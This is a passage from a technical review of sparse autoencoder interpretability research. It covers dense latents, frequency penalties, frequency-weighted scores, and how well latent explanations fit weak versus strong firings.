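The decline with L0 and the decline with frequency may be the same effect. At a fixed dictionary size, doubling L0 doubles the average firing frequency. If frequent latents are harder to interpret, the score will fall as L0 rises even when latents of any given frequency are as interpretable as before. Smith and colleagues instead suggest that stronger pressure toward sparsity produces latents with a single meaning. The plots against frequency would help to separate the two explanations, because if Smith and colleagues are right, latents at the same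 frequency should be less interpretable in the less sparse SAEs.

In one contrary result, the SAEs with the frequency penalty became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point. The team had no good explanation and did not investigate further. One possibility is that firings from other latents dilute those from the dense ones. Suppose dense latents account for 5 firings per token and score 0.1 on average, while all other latents score 0.6. If the penalty holds the dense firings at 5, the frequency-weighted score rises from 0.52 at an L0 of 30 to 0.58 at an L0 of 100. If dense firings instead grew to 30 of the 100, as they might without the penalty, the score would fall to 0.45. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would require only the frequency histograms and the per-latent scores.

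SAEs with the frequency penalty still had some frequent, interpretable latents at every sparsity level. We should expect some, because some concepts are common. The forum post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* argues that standard SAEs damage latents for general concepts, such as parts of speech, through feature absorption, where a general latent stops firing whenever a more specific one covers the case. It predicts that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, will be much better at finding these general latents. The post does not give a frequency-weighted score to support this prediction.

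The test may also be harder for dense latents. A judge can most easily tell whether a latent fires at all, but a latent that fires on 10% of tokens would fail to fire in only about 4% of 30-token passages if its firings were independent. The judge therefore usually has to rank strong activations above weak ones, which is difficult even with a decent explanation. Part of the decline with frequency could come from the test, but how much is unknown. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, and it was reported in informal notes that the team judged unsuitable for a paper.

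### Does the penalty only split the problem up?

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty improves on the standard one. They had not tried the new SAEs on tasks such as steering. They also doubted whether removing dense latents is the right aim, since some may be meaningful in ways nobody can yet interpret. Their main worry was that the penalty might split each dense uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable, "sweeping the problem under the rug". They added that this might already be happening in Gated SAEs.

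The formula rewards splitting a frequent latent into rarer ones, whether or not the rarer ones are interpretable. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens has a penalty of $3\lambda$. Ten latents that replace it, each firing on a different 5% of tokens, have a combined penalty of $0.75\lambda$ with the same L0.

The frequency-weighted score is less vulnerable to this splitting than the uniform score, because the ten pieces together carry exactly the weight of the original latent. If each piece is as uninterpretable as the original, the frequency-weighted score does not change. Splitting into equally bad pieces therefore can't by itself explain the gains that the team saw, since the score improves only if some of the firings now belong to latents with better ratings. The pieces might still earn better ratings without being closer to anything the model uses. A piece that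 fires on 5% of tokens could have a recognisable pattern simply because training had to divide the tokens somehow.

A reader raised a version of this objection under the post, suggesting that the frequent latents might be axes of a space that the model uses on most tokens. Breaking them up would then make the dictionary less faithful to the model while raising its interpretability scores. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, since the usual sparsity penalty at least has the rationale of describing the activations briefly. One of the team replied that something pathological like this was quite plausible. Another reply was that ad hoc training methods are fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader agreed, but said that automated interpretability scores do not robustly measure that. I think this is the strongest point in the exchange,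 because nearly all the evidence for the frequency penalty comes from those scores.

The penalty has since gone into a large release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main sparsity penalty is quadratic in the number of active latents on a token, centred on a target $L_0^\star$:

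$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

Despite its similar name, this penalty differs from the quadratic-frequency penalty. It keeps the number of active latents near the target regardless of which latents they are, so the team added a second penalty on high-frequency latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that this "prevented the formation of high-frequency features". The release also combines the second penalty with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which Smith and colleagues had not tried.

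Other groups have kept the plain penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU SAEs for the Qwen3 chat models and penalises the number of active latents directly, so its training puts no pressure on the spread of firing frequencies.

### Proteins and images

Evidence from outside language models is thinner and mixed. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the protein study, found almost no clearly interpretable latents in its high-frequency band, but gives no count. In the lower-frequency band the team studied next, 17 of 141 latents (12%) passed the intruder test, so the rarer latents were not very interpretable either.

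This dictionary is also unusually dense. It has 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active on each residue (one amino acid in the protein chain), so the average latent is active on 12.5% of residues. A latent that fired this often in a language model would already count as dense. A "high-frequency band" in this dictionary therefore covers firing rates well above those typical of the Gemma dictionaries.

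The judge may have further lowered the scores of frequent latents, because it relied heavily on whether the highlighted residues were all the same amino acid. A rule that used only the residues' identities picked the intruder in 36.3% of 5,640 trials, compared with 34.3% for the judge. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common residue matched that of the other examples, the judge was right 15% of the time, no better than guessing. The most common amino acid makes up only about a tenth of the residues in proteins, so a latent that fires on a larger share of residues has to fire on several kinds. A judge that looks for one amino acid will tend to rate such a latent uninterpretable, even if it tracks a structural property that those residues share.

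Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found a positive relationship between firing rate and interpretability in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They trained TopK SAEs with 30,000 latents, 64 of them active per image, on the network's final summary vector for each image. They measured interpretability as clarity, the visual similarity of the 20 images that activate a latent most strongly. Most latents had low clarity. In the largest analysis, of 17,455 latents that fired on at least 20 images, clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly the latent fired on its top images. Its correlation with firing rate was weaker but still positive, and appeared mainly on a logarithmic scale. Dreyer and colleagues note that this contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability.

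The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because clarity covers only a latent's top 20 images. Those are all the firings of a latent that fires on 20 images, but only the strongest 0.1% for one that fires on 20,000. A frequent latent's top 20 are chosen from far more images, which could by itself produce a positive correlation between frequency and clarity. The DeepMind score draws examples from every quantile of activation strength, so a latent scores lower if it is clear at its strongest activations but muddled elsewhere. Both findings can hold if frequent latents have recognisable strongest activations and a great many vague weaker ones.

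### Who reports the weighted score

Frequency-weighted scores seem to have remained rare since the post recommended them. SAEBench, *Tree SAE* and *ScopeSAE* all rate uniform samples of latents, and Wang and colleagues used SAEBench's score unchanged. These papers are not a survey of the field, but they include a standard benchmark and recent proposals for better SAEs, where a new scoring method would probably be adopted first. The frequency penalty has been adopted more widely than the score that motivated it, at least within DeepMind.

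*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which proposes new sparsity penalties for TopK SAEs, reports a "weighted purity" for latents. Purity is the share of a latent's activating inputs that belong to its most common class, and the weighted version counts strong activations more heavily. The paper then takes a plain average over all latents that fire at least once, so latents that fire often count no more than those that fire rarely.

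Purity also depends on firing frequency by construction. A latent that fires on a single input is always 100% pure. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, a latent that fires on 10% of inputs can be at most 1% pure, however meaningful it is, because each class contains only 0.1% of the inputs. Weighting purity by frequency would therefore lower the score of almost any dictionary, and the drop would be weak evidence of whether people can understand its frequent latents.

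## Do frequently firing latents have meanings that the scores miss?

In the DeepMind experiment, latents scored lower the more often they fired. A low score can mean that a latent is a by-product of training that matches nothing in the model, or that it tracks something real that a judge cannot recognise from short pieces of text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) makes the fullest case that many dense, or frequently firing, latents track something real. It mostly studies the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents that reconstruct the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model. The residual stream is the running activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

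### Does the density come from the model?

If dense latents were only a side effect of training, they should appear whatever the activations contain. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a TopK SAE on layer 25 and finding the subspace that its dense latents span, which is the set of all directions their combinations can produce. They removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, whether it had 16,384 latents or 32,768. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE did learn dense latents. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents either. Their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

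The comparison with non-dense latents is fairly strict because this control probably removed more directions. Most dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so 100 of them span roughly 50 directions, while 100 unrelated latents span about 100. The control may have removed less variance, however.

The experiment shows that the activations vary along certain directions on a large share of tokens. This variation need not come from a single concept, because many rare concepts that overlap on the same few directions could produce the same result.

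### Opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues measure pairing with an antipodality score. With $e_i$ for the direction that latent $i$'s encoder reads and $d_i$ for the direction that its decoder writes, the score is

$$a_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big[\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\big]$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A latent whose cosines with its partner are both −0.95 scores 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but in practice scores approach 1 only when both cosines are close to −1. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appears in a TopK SAE for GPT-2. According to the abstract of an earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two latents in a pair never fire on the same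 token.

Pairs make sense because a latent's activation cannot be negative, so a quantity that moves both above and below its usual value needs one latent for each direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyzes the case of a single varying quantity $x$ and the original L1 penalty. To reconstruct $x$ exactly, the latents must together supply the distance between $x$ and the SAE's constant offset $b$, so the penalty is proportional to the average of $|x - b|$. That average is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$. Then $x$ lies above $b$ on at most half of tokens and below it on at most half, so neither latent fires on more than 50% of tokens. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' description of dense latents as firing on 10% to 50% of tokens.

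If $x$ sits at its minimum on more than half of tokens, the median is that minimum, so no values lie below it and one latent is enough. Dorrell also shows that a third latent never helps, even when a few values of $x$ are extreme. The derivation covers an idealised dictionary, not the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope. Penalising the number of active latents should have a similar effect when most values lie near the middle, because the SAE can leave both latents off wherever $x$ is close to $b$.

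Two opposite directions can represent separate concepts rather than one quantity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines a toy network that stores two separate concepts in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. A network can save space this way if the concepts rarely occur together. This works less well for dense concepts, because two independent concepts that were each active on 30% of tokens would occur together on 9% of them and partly cancel. A pair of opposite dense latents is therefore more likely to represent one two-sided quantity, or two mutually exclusive states, than two unrelated concepts.

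### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort dense latents into six classes. They chose reasonable cutoffs and do not expect the tests to be perfect.

| Class | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 between the activation along the latent's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text |
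| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes that steering causes go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | A score above 0.2 for how much of the encoder direction lies in the 10 directions with the least direct effect on the next token |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or of the 100 it most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
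| Principal-component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance |

To study position latents, the team used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Latents that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. Adding artificial line breaks did not disturb a paragraph-tracking latent, which suggests that it follows real paragraph breaks and not the formatting. A dense representation of position is unsurprising because position matters on every token, if only because the model has to judge when a sentence is due to end.

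The context-binding latents are in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text, but what they respond to changes with the text. In one document, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues gave it at least 400 tokens of a document and collected the phrases in the document that activated each member of a pair. The model continued the text once without steering and once with steering toward each member. To steer, they removed the pair's axis from the activation and added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the document. A language model then judged which member's phrases each continuation resembled. Among the cases where steering changed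 this judgment, a direction with no consistent effect would shift about half toward the chosen member. One pair at layer 13 reached 81.5%, and one at layer 12 reached 76.5%.

For the 11 pairs that did best, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with phrases from the same document, and 53% to 80% unclear when the phrases came from other documents. A latent with one recognisable meaning would not show this gap, because its phrases would have something in common whichever document they came from. The latents may still have a single meaning too abstract for the judge to name, which Sun and colleagues say is hard to rule out.

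The unembedding matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Nullspace latents are associated with directions in that vector that have hardly any direct effect on the scores, even though the model puts a lot of activation there. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents are above the cutoff for this class. Of these, 75% are dense, and they account for 40% of all dense latents in that SAE.

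These directions can still change the prediction, because the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length before computing the scores. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and the nullspace part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the part that affects the scores to 0.6. Without the nullspace part, the other part would have length 1 after rescaling, and all the differences between scores would be two-thirds larger. The prediction would be more confident, with lower entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens).

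Sun and colleagues tested this by holding the activation constant along each direction strongly aligned with the nullspace and measuring the change in entropy over 10,000 tokens, with 50 random latents for comparison. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than the random ones, especially latent 14325. Its effect shrank substantially when they held the rescaling factor fixed. The combined activation of this latent and its partner correlates strongly with the model's entropy. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so lying in the nullspace does not by itself explain a latent's function.

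Alphabet latents relate to the first letter of the next token. Layer 25 has 114 of them, and the 21 that are dense make up 20% of that layer's dense latents. One alphabet latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Latents for narrower groups, such as tokens beginning with "br", fire on only about 0.6% of tokens.

For meaningful-word latents, the team used about 200,000 tokens labelled with parts of speech. Many dense latents in the early layers reach an AUC of about 0.8. Here the prediction and the outcome are both yes-or-no, so the AUC is the average of the share of firing tokens that are content words and the share of silent tokens that are not. An AUC of 0.8 therefore means the description is wrong for roughly one token in five.

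In the last and least informative class, one pair of latents consistently reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance, but the team could not readily interpret such latents. An earlier abstract, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. In the fuller study, this held only for the first direction, and other dense latents had little of their length in even the top five directions.

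### What a text excerpt leaves out

For many dense latents, the text shown to the judge lacks the information needed to predict when they fire. If a latent tracks the distance from the start of a document, the same sentence will activate it differently at token 40 and at token 900, and a judge who sees only the sentence cannot tell where in the document it appears. The judge also rates one latent at a time. If two latents cover opposite halves of one axis, a judge rating one of them sees no activation on tokens that fall in the other's half, although the model may use both halves.

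No single explanation works for a context-binding latent, because a specific one will fail on the next document and a vague one will fit almost any text. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain one such latent from phrases in a single document, it gave specific answers, including a rock band and a series of novels. With phrases from different documents, it gave vague answers, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

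An entropy-regulating latent's activation depends on how uncertain the model is, which the judge can only guess from the words. The tokens it promotes are mostly obscure ones that the model rarely saw in training, so listing them doesn't help either. Alphabet latents are easier to interpret because the tokens they promote show their meaning, but the words on which they fire need not have anything in common.

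Text excerpts contain the cue for a latent that fires on meaningful words, such as nouns and verbs. But nearly every passage has a noun or a verb, so a judge who always answers that the latent fires somewhere in the passage will almost always be right.

### What remains unexplained

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They also classified latents leniently, since a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. Counting half of the invented dictionary's dense latents as interpretable would raise its frequency-weighted score from 35% to 51%, still far below the uniform score of 95%.

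Some of the remaining latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse concepts, as Sun and colleagues suggest. For example, a latent might fire whenever any of 200 unrelated concepts is present, each on one token in 500. If the concepts occur independently, the latent fires on 33% of tokens, although each concept is sparse. The retraining test cannot detect this, because removing the latent's direction removes the part that all 200 concepts share.

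Dense latents may also span the right subspace without matching the directions that the model uses. Let $a$ and $b$ be two quantities that vary on nearly every token, such as position in the sentence and position in the paragraph. An SAE can represent them with one latent for each, or with latents for $a + b$ and $a - b$, and recover both exactly either way. If $a$ and $b$ were sparse, the sparsity penalty would favour separate latents, because a token with only $a$ active would need one latent instead of two. When both are almost always active, the two options need about the same number of latents, so little pushes the SAE toward the directions that the model uses.

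This explanation has better evidence than mixtures of sparse concepts do. The 2025 workshop abstract reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Sun and colleagues also had trouble separating sentence-tracking from paragraph-tracking latents and mention mixed axes as a possible reason. In such cases the subspace is real but the individual latents are partly arbitrary, so scoring latents one by one would understate how interpretable the subspace is.

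However, stability across training runs may not be enough to make a dense latent interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* compared the most and least stable latents within a high-frequency band in a protein model and found no difference in interpretability.

A badly chosen L0 could also muddle the latents for dense concepts that are themselves clear. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 50 known concepts, with 11 active at a time on average. By their settings, 41 of the concepts were active more than 10% of the time. With an L0 of 11, the SAE found all the concepts. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several concepts, and the latents for frequent concepts suffered most. Training favours mixing at an L0 of 5 because the mixed dictionary has a lower squared error than the correct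 one (2.73 against 4.88).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250, whereas most of the open SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. A low L0 probably doesn't account for all the unexplained dense latents. Smith and colleagues found that frequency-weighted scores fell as L0 rose, and Sun and colleagues found that changing L0 neither removed the principal-component latents nor added many more. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not score dense latents separately, and Sun and colleagues used one L0 per layer for most of their classification, so it is still unclear whether the unexplained dense latents would become interpretable at an L0 of 200.

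### Should training remove them?

Penalizing dense latents makes sense if they are noisy mixtures of rare concepts, since the penalty might push the SAE to learn those concepts separately. But it could also make the dictionary less faithful to the model. A reader raised this worry in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the DeepMind post that introduced the frequency penalty. For example, the penalty might replace one latent for "early in the sentence" with separate latents for early positions in news, recipes and legal text. Each would be easy to explain and the scores would rise, even if the model stores sentence position in the same direction everywhere.

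The team conceded that the concern was plausible and said they would probably have checked the method more if they had continued working on SAEs. One member hoped for more research on dense latents, whether it led to better ways of interpreting them or to better training.

Sun and colleagues took their results as a challenge to such penalties, and suggested SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored both the penalty and this criticism of it. DeepMind still kept a penalty on high-frequency latents in Gemma Scope 2. Running the six tests on SAEs with and without the penalty would show whether the position and entropy signals stay in a few latents, split across many, or move into the error term.

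## Is a latent interpretable every time it fires?

A frequency-weighted score gives every firing of a latent the same interpretability rating. If a rater accepts the explanation "Arabic script", every token on which the latent fires counts as understood, including tokens without Arabic script. But a latent can fire at any strength between zero and its maximum, a range called its activation spectrum, and explanations usually fit the strong firings better than the weak ones.

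### Strong and weak firings

The Arabic-script latent in the 2023 dictionary is less specific to Arabic script when it fires weakly. Arabic script makes up 81% of all the tokens on which it fires, but Bricken and colleagues found that this share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share of Arabic script in the training text, so the weak firings are informative, although most of them are on other text.

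The same study looked for this pattern more widely, and its annotator rated the higher of 11 activation intervals as more consistent with the overall explanation than the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues thought this might mean that the latents were not quite right, for instance because a learned direction sat at a slight angle to the ideal one. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the concept it should track and leans toward an unrelated concept at right angles to that concept. An input with strength 10 along the right concept then activates the latent at 9.5, and an input with strength 10 along the unrelated one activates it at 3.1. The strongest firings are then all on the right concept, but the weak ones include text about the unrelated one.

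Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They picked four latents with straightforward meanings and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 firings of each from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text that activated the latent). The strong firings all matched their descriptions well, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The strongest firings of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

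Templeton and colleagues gave several possible reasons. Activation strength may encode the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the latent may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated concepts imperfectly, concepts may interfere with each other inside the model, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strength. If strength encodes confidence, a weak firing on text about another bridge reflects a reasonable guess, and marking it as a failure is too harsh.

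The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates, by eye from one published histogram, that the Golden Gate label fits fewer than 10% of that latent's firings, and perhaps only about 1%. Evenly spaced activation intervals hide how many firings are weak, because the top and bottom intervals get equal space on the page even if the bottom one holds a hundred times as many firings. The post recommends printing the share of firings beside each interval.

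### Why top examples overstate understanding

Language models usually write a latent's explanation from the text on which it fires most strongly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still uses the ten highest-activating sentences for each latent. If the weak firings differ from the strong ones, the explanation describes only the strong ones.

Testing the explanation on strong firings then hides the error. SAEBench favors strong activations when it picks its four firing sequences, so weak firings have little influence on the score. Its ten random sequences seldom help. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens in all. Ten random 128-token sequences would contain no firing about 88% of the time. If the strongest examples all mentioned Socrates, the explanation "Socrates" would probably pass even though the latent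 also fires on Los Angeles.

Explanations score better when the explainer sees a wider range of firings. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared three ways of choosing examples, for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Choosing them at random from all firings, or in fixed numbers from each quantile of activation strength, gave significantly better scores than choosing only the strongest.

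### Accuracy by decile

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* measured how a latent's interpretability changes with how strongly it fires. It studied four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each SAE had 32 latents active per token. Each trial of the paper's intruder test used four passages where the latent fired and one where it didn't. The four came from the same decile of the latent's activations, so each trial tested firings of similar strength.

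People were 65% accurate on average and 78% accurate in the highest deciles of firing strength, while guessing would give 20%. If people either recognised the pattern or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 56% of trials overall and 73% of trials with strong firings. Accuracy was lowest for weak firings but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% even in the low deciles.

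Each decile holds a tenth of a latent's firings, so the 65% figure already weights all firings equally within each latent. A study that used only the passages where each latent fires most strongly would have reported a figure closer to 78%.

The study also tested whether a latent means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages now activated the latent, but one, the intruder, came from a different activation decile. If latents only marked a single concept as present or absent, passages from different deciles would look alike and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, would find the intruder about 20% of the time. It found the intruder 51% of the time when four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom, but only about 13% of the time with four weak passages and one strong one. The study concludes that most latents can't both have a single meaning and simply be on or off. The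 asymmetry is harder to explain, because the intruder should be about equally easy to find in both cases if a latent tracked the degree of one quantity. Perhaps the strong passage looks like the most typical example of the pattern, so the judge picks one of the vaguer passages instead.

The kind of dictionary also matters. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts a component's output from the component's input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two on the MLP layers of several small models. They wrote each explanation from 40 passages where the latent fired, four from each of ten quantiles. They then tested it on another 50 passages where the latent fired, also spread evenly across the quantiles, and 50 where it didn't.

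For Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, detection accuracy was 70.2% for the SAE and 78.7% for the transcoder, and fuzzing accuracy was 74.6% and 85.4%. Accuracy fell toward the weaker activation quantiles in both, but more slowly in the transcoder. Paulo and colleagues infer that transcoder latents probably keep a single meaning over more of their activation range. The scores average about 500 latents equally, so they don't show whether the latents that fire most often share this advantage.

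### Scoring firings instead of latents

To weight by firing, divide each latent's spectrum into bands and score each band separately. Let $q_{ik}$ be the share of latent $i$'s firings that fall in band $k$, $a_{ik}$ their average activation, and $s_{ik}$ how well the explanation fits them. With $p_i$ for firing frequency, as before, the score can weight each band by its share of firings or by its share of activation mass, the sum of the activation values:

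$$S_{\text{firing}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i \sum_k q_{ik}\, s_{ik}}{\sum_i p_i} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{mass}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i \sum_k q_{ik}\, a_{ik}\, s_{ik}}{\sum_i p_i \sum_k q_{ik}\, a_{ik}}$$

The mass version needs decoder directions of equal length for the same reason that mean dominance does. If the bands within each latent all have the same score, $S_{\text{firing}}$ reduces to the ordinary frequency-weighted score.

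Suppose a hypothetical latent fires 1,000 times in a sample of text, with a maximum activation of 11. The strongest 100 firings are spread evenly between 1 and 11, averaging 6, and the latent's explanation fits all of them. The other 900 lie between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, and the explanation fits one in ten of them.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest firings | 10 / 10 | 100% |
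| Average of 11 equal intervals | (10 × 1 + 0.1) / 11 | 92% |
| Share of activation mass | (600 + 45) / (600 + 450) | 61% |
| Share of firings | (100 + 90) / 1,000 | 19% |

If a study judges this latent interpretable from its strongest examples and then weights it by firing frequency, all 1,000 firings count as understood, although the explanation fits only 190. The averaged-interval rule gives nearly as high a count, because the 900 weak firings all fall in one of the 11 intervals.

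A team can estimate either score without building the bands. It can sample firings from a stretch of text, uniformly at random or, for the mass version, with probability proportional to activation, and ask a judge whether the latent's explanation fits each one. The judge must also see passages where the latent doesn't fire, because an explanation as vague as "English text" fits nearly every firing and would otherwise score close to the maximum.

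The better rule depends on whether weak firings matter to the model. Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations have larger effects, so interpreting them correctly matters most. The argument is strong in their one-layer model, because a latent's effect on the next-token scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They admit that they have no conclusive argument for deeper models. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without much increase in reconstruction error.

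Reconstruction error would barely change because it depends on squared activation. The invented latent's weak firings hold 43% of the mass but, if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 6% of the squared activation. The weak firings could still matter, though. If most latents were like this one, about 45 of the 50 latents active on a typical token would be firing weakly, and their small contributions might add up to something the model uses.

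Weak firings also matter when a latent is used as an alarm. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of shutting a system down when its "code error" latent fires, which would produce too many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases. With the invented latent, an alarm triggered by any activation above zero would be false 810 times out of 1,000. An alarm triggered only by activations above 1 would never be false, but it would miss 90 of the 190 cases in which the latent fires on its concept.

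### When the concept is present and the latent stays silent

Everything so far concerns specificity, which asks whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity asks whether the latent fires when the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fires}) \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept})$$

In machine learning these are usually called precision and recall. In medical statistics, "specificity" instead means the share of cases without the concept in which a test is negative. That measure would be almost useless here, because a latent that rarely fires is inactive on nearly all tokens, whatever it responds to.

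A latent can be perfectly specific and still miss many cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. The Arabic-script latent did not fire on the prefix that means "the" in five of the examples Bricken and colleagues looked at. A different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places, so the dictionary still represented the script there.

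Feature absorption systematically produces such gaps. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and adds both to the activation whenever it reads "short". An SAE could learn a latent for each direction, and both would fire on "short". It could instead give the "short" latent a direction equal to the sum of the two and leave the "starts with S" latent off. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

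The "starts with S" latent then fires on "small" and "seven" but not on "short". Its explanation looks right because every word it fires on starts with S. The other latent's explanation, "the word short", leaves out the spelling information that latent now carries. If words starting with S made up 6% of tokens, and common words with their own latents accounted for half of those, the "starts with S" latent would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 50%. Its firing frequency would drop from 6% to 3%, halving its weight in a frequency-weighted score, but its own specificity score would stay at 100%. Scoring each firing separately would not reveal the problem either, because it would cover only the words on which the latent fires.

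Measuring sensitivity requires text that contains the concept, chosen without regard to whether the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to do without bias. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate latent fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. That sentence is a very central example of the concept, so the result is weak evidence that the latent fires on ordinary mentions.

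Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of latents at scale. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and had GPT-4.1 mini write ten new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages on which it fires. The method uses no written explanation, so a bad explanation can't lower the score.

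The study covered 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the auto-interpretability score (0.24) and hardly at all with firing frequency (−0.06). Of the 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages did not explain these failures. In a blinded test, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

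Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million, so the rate of missed passages roughly doubled. The decline remained after they controlled for firing frequency, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested at smaller dictionary sizes. At a given size, dictionaries with more active latents per token were more sensitive.

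Absorption would produce both patterns, since a larger dictionary has room for more specific latents and a tighter sparsity limit favors using them. It may not be the only cause, because sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to preserve general latents. Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy.

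Tian and colleagues computed these averages only over latents that had at least 15 firing passages in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those passages after shortening. These rules excluded 51% of latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Excluding rare latents matters little for a question about typical firings, but the shortening rule also excludes latents that depend on long contexts, however often they fire. The new passages mostly imitate strong firings, and any activation above zero counts as a success, so a latent that responds strongly to the real examples and barely to the imitations would still get a perfect score.

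*SynthSAEBench* (2026) doesn't need to find suitable text because it uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. It matches each latent to the closest concept and computes precision and recall directly. It too counts any activation above zero as a firing, and it reports the plain average across latents, so a latent that fires constantly has the same weight as one that almost never fires.

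## How much of the activation variance do interpretable latents explain?

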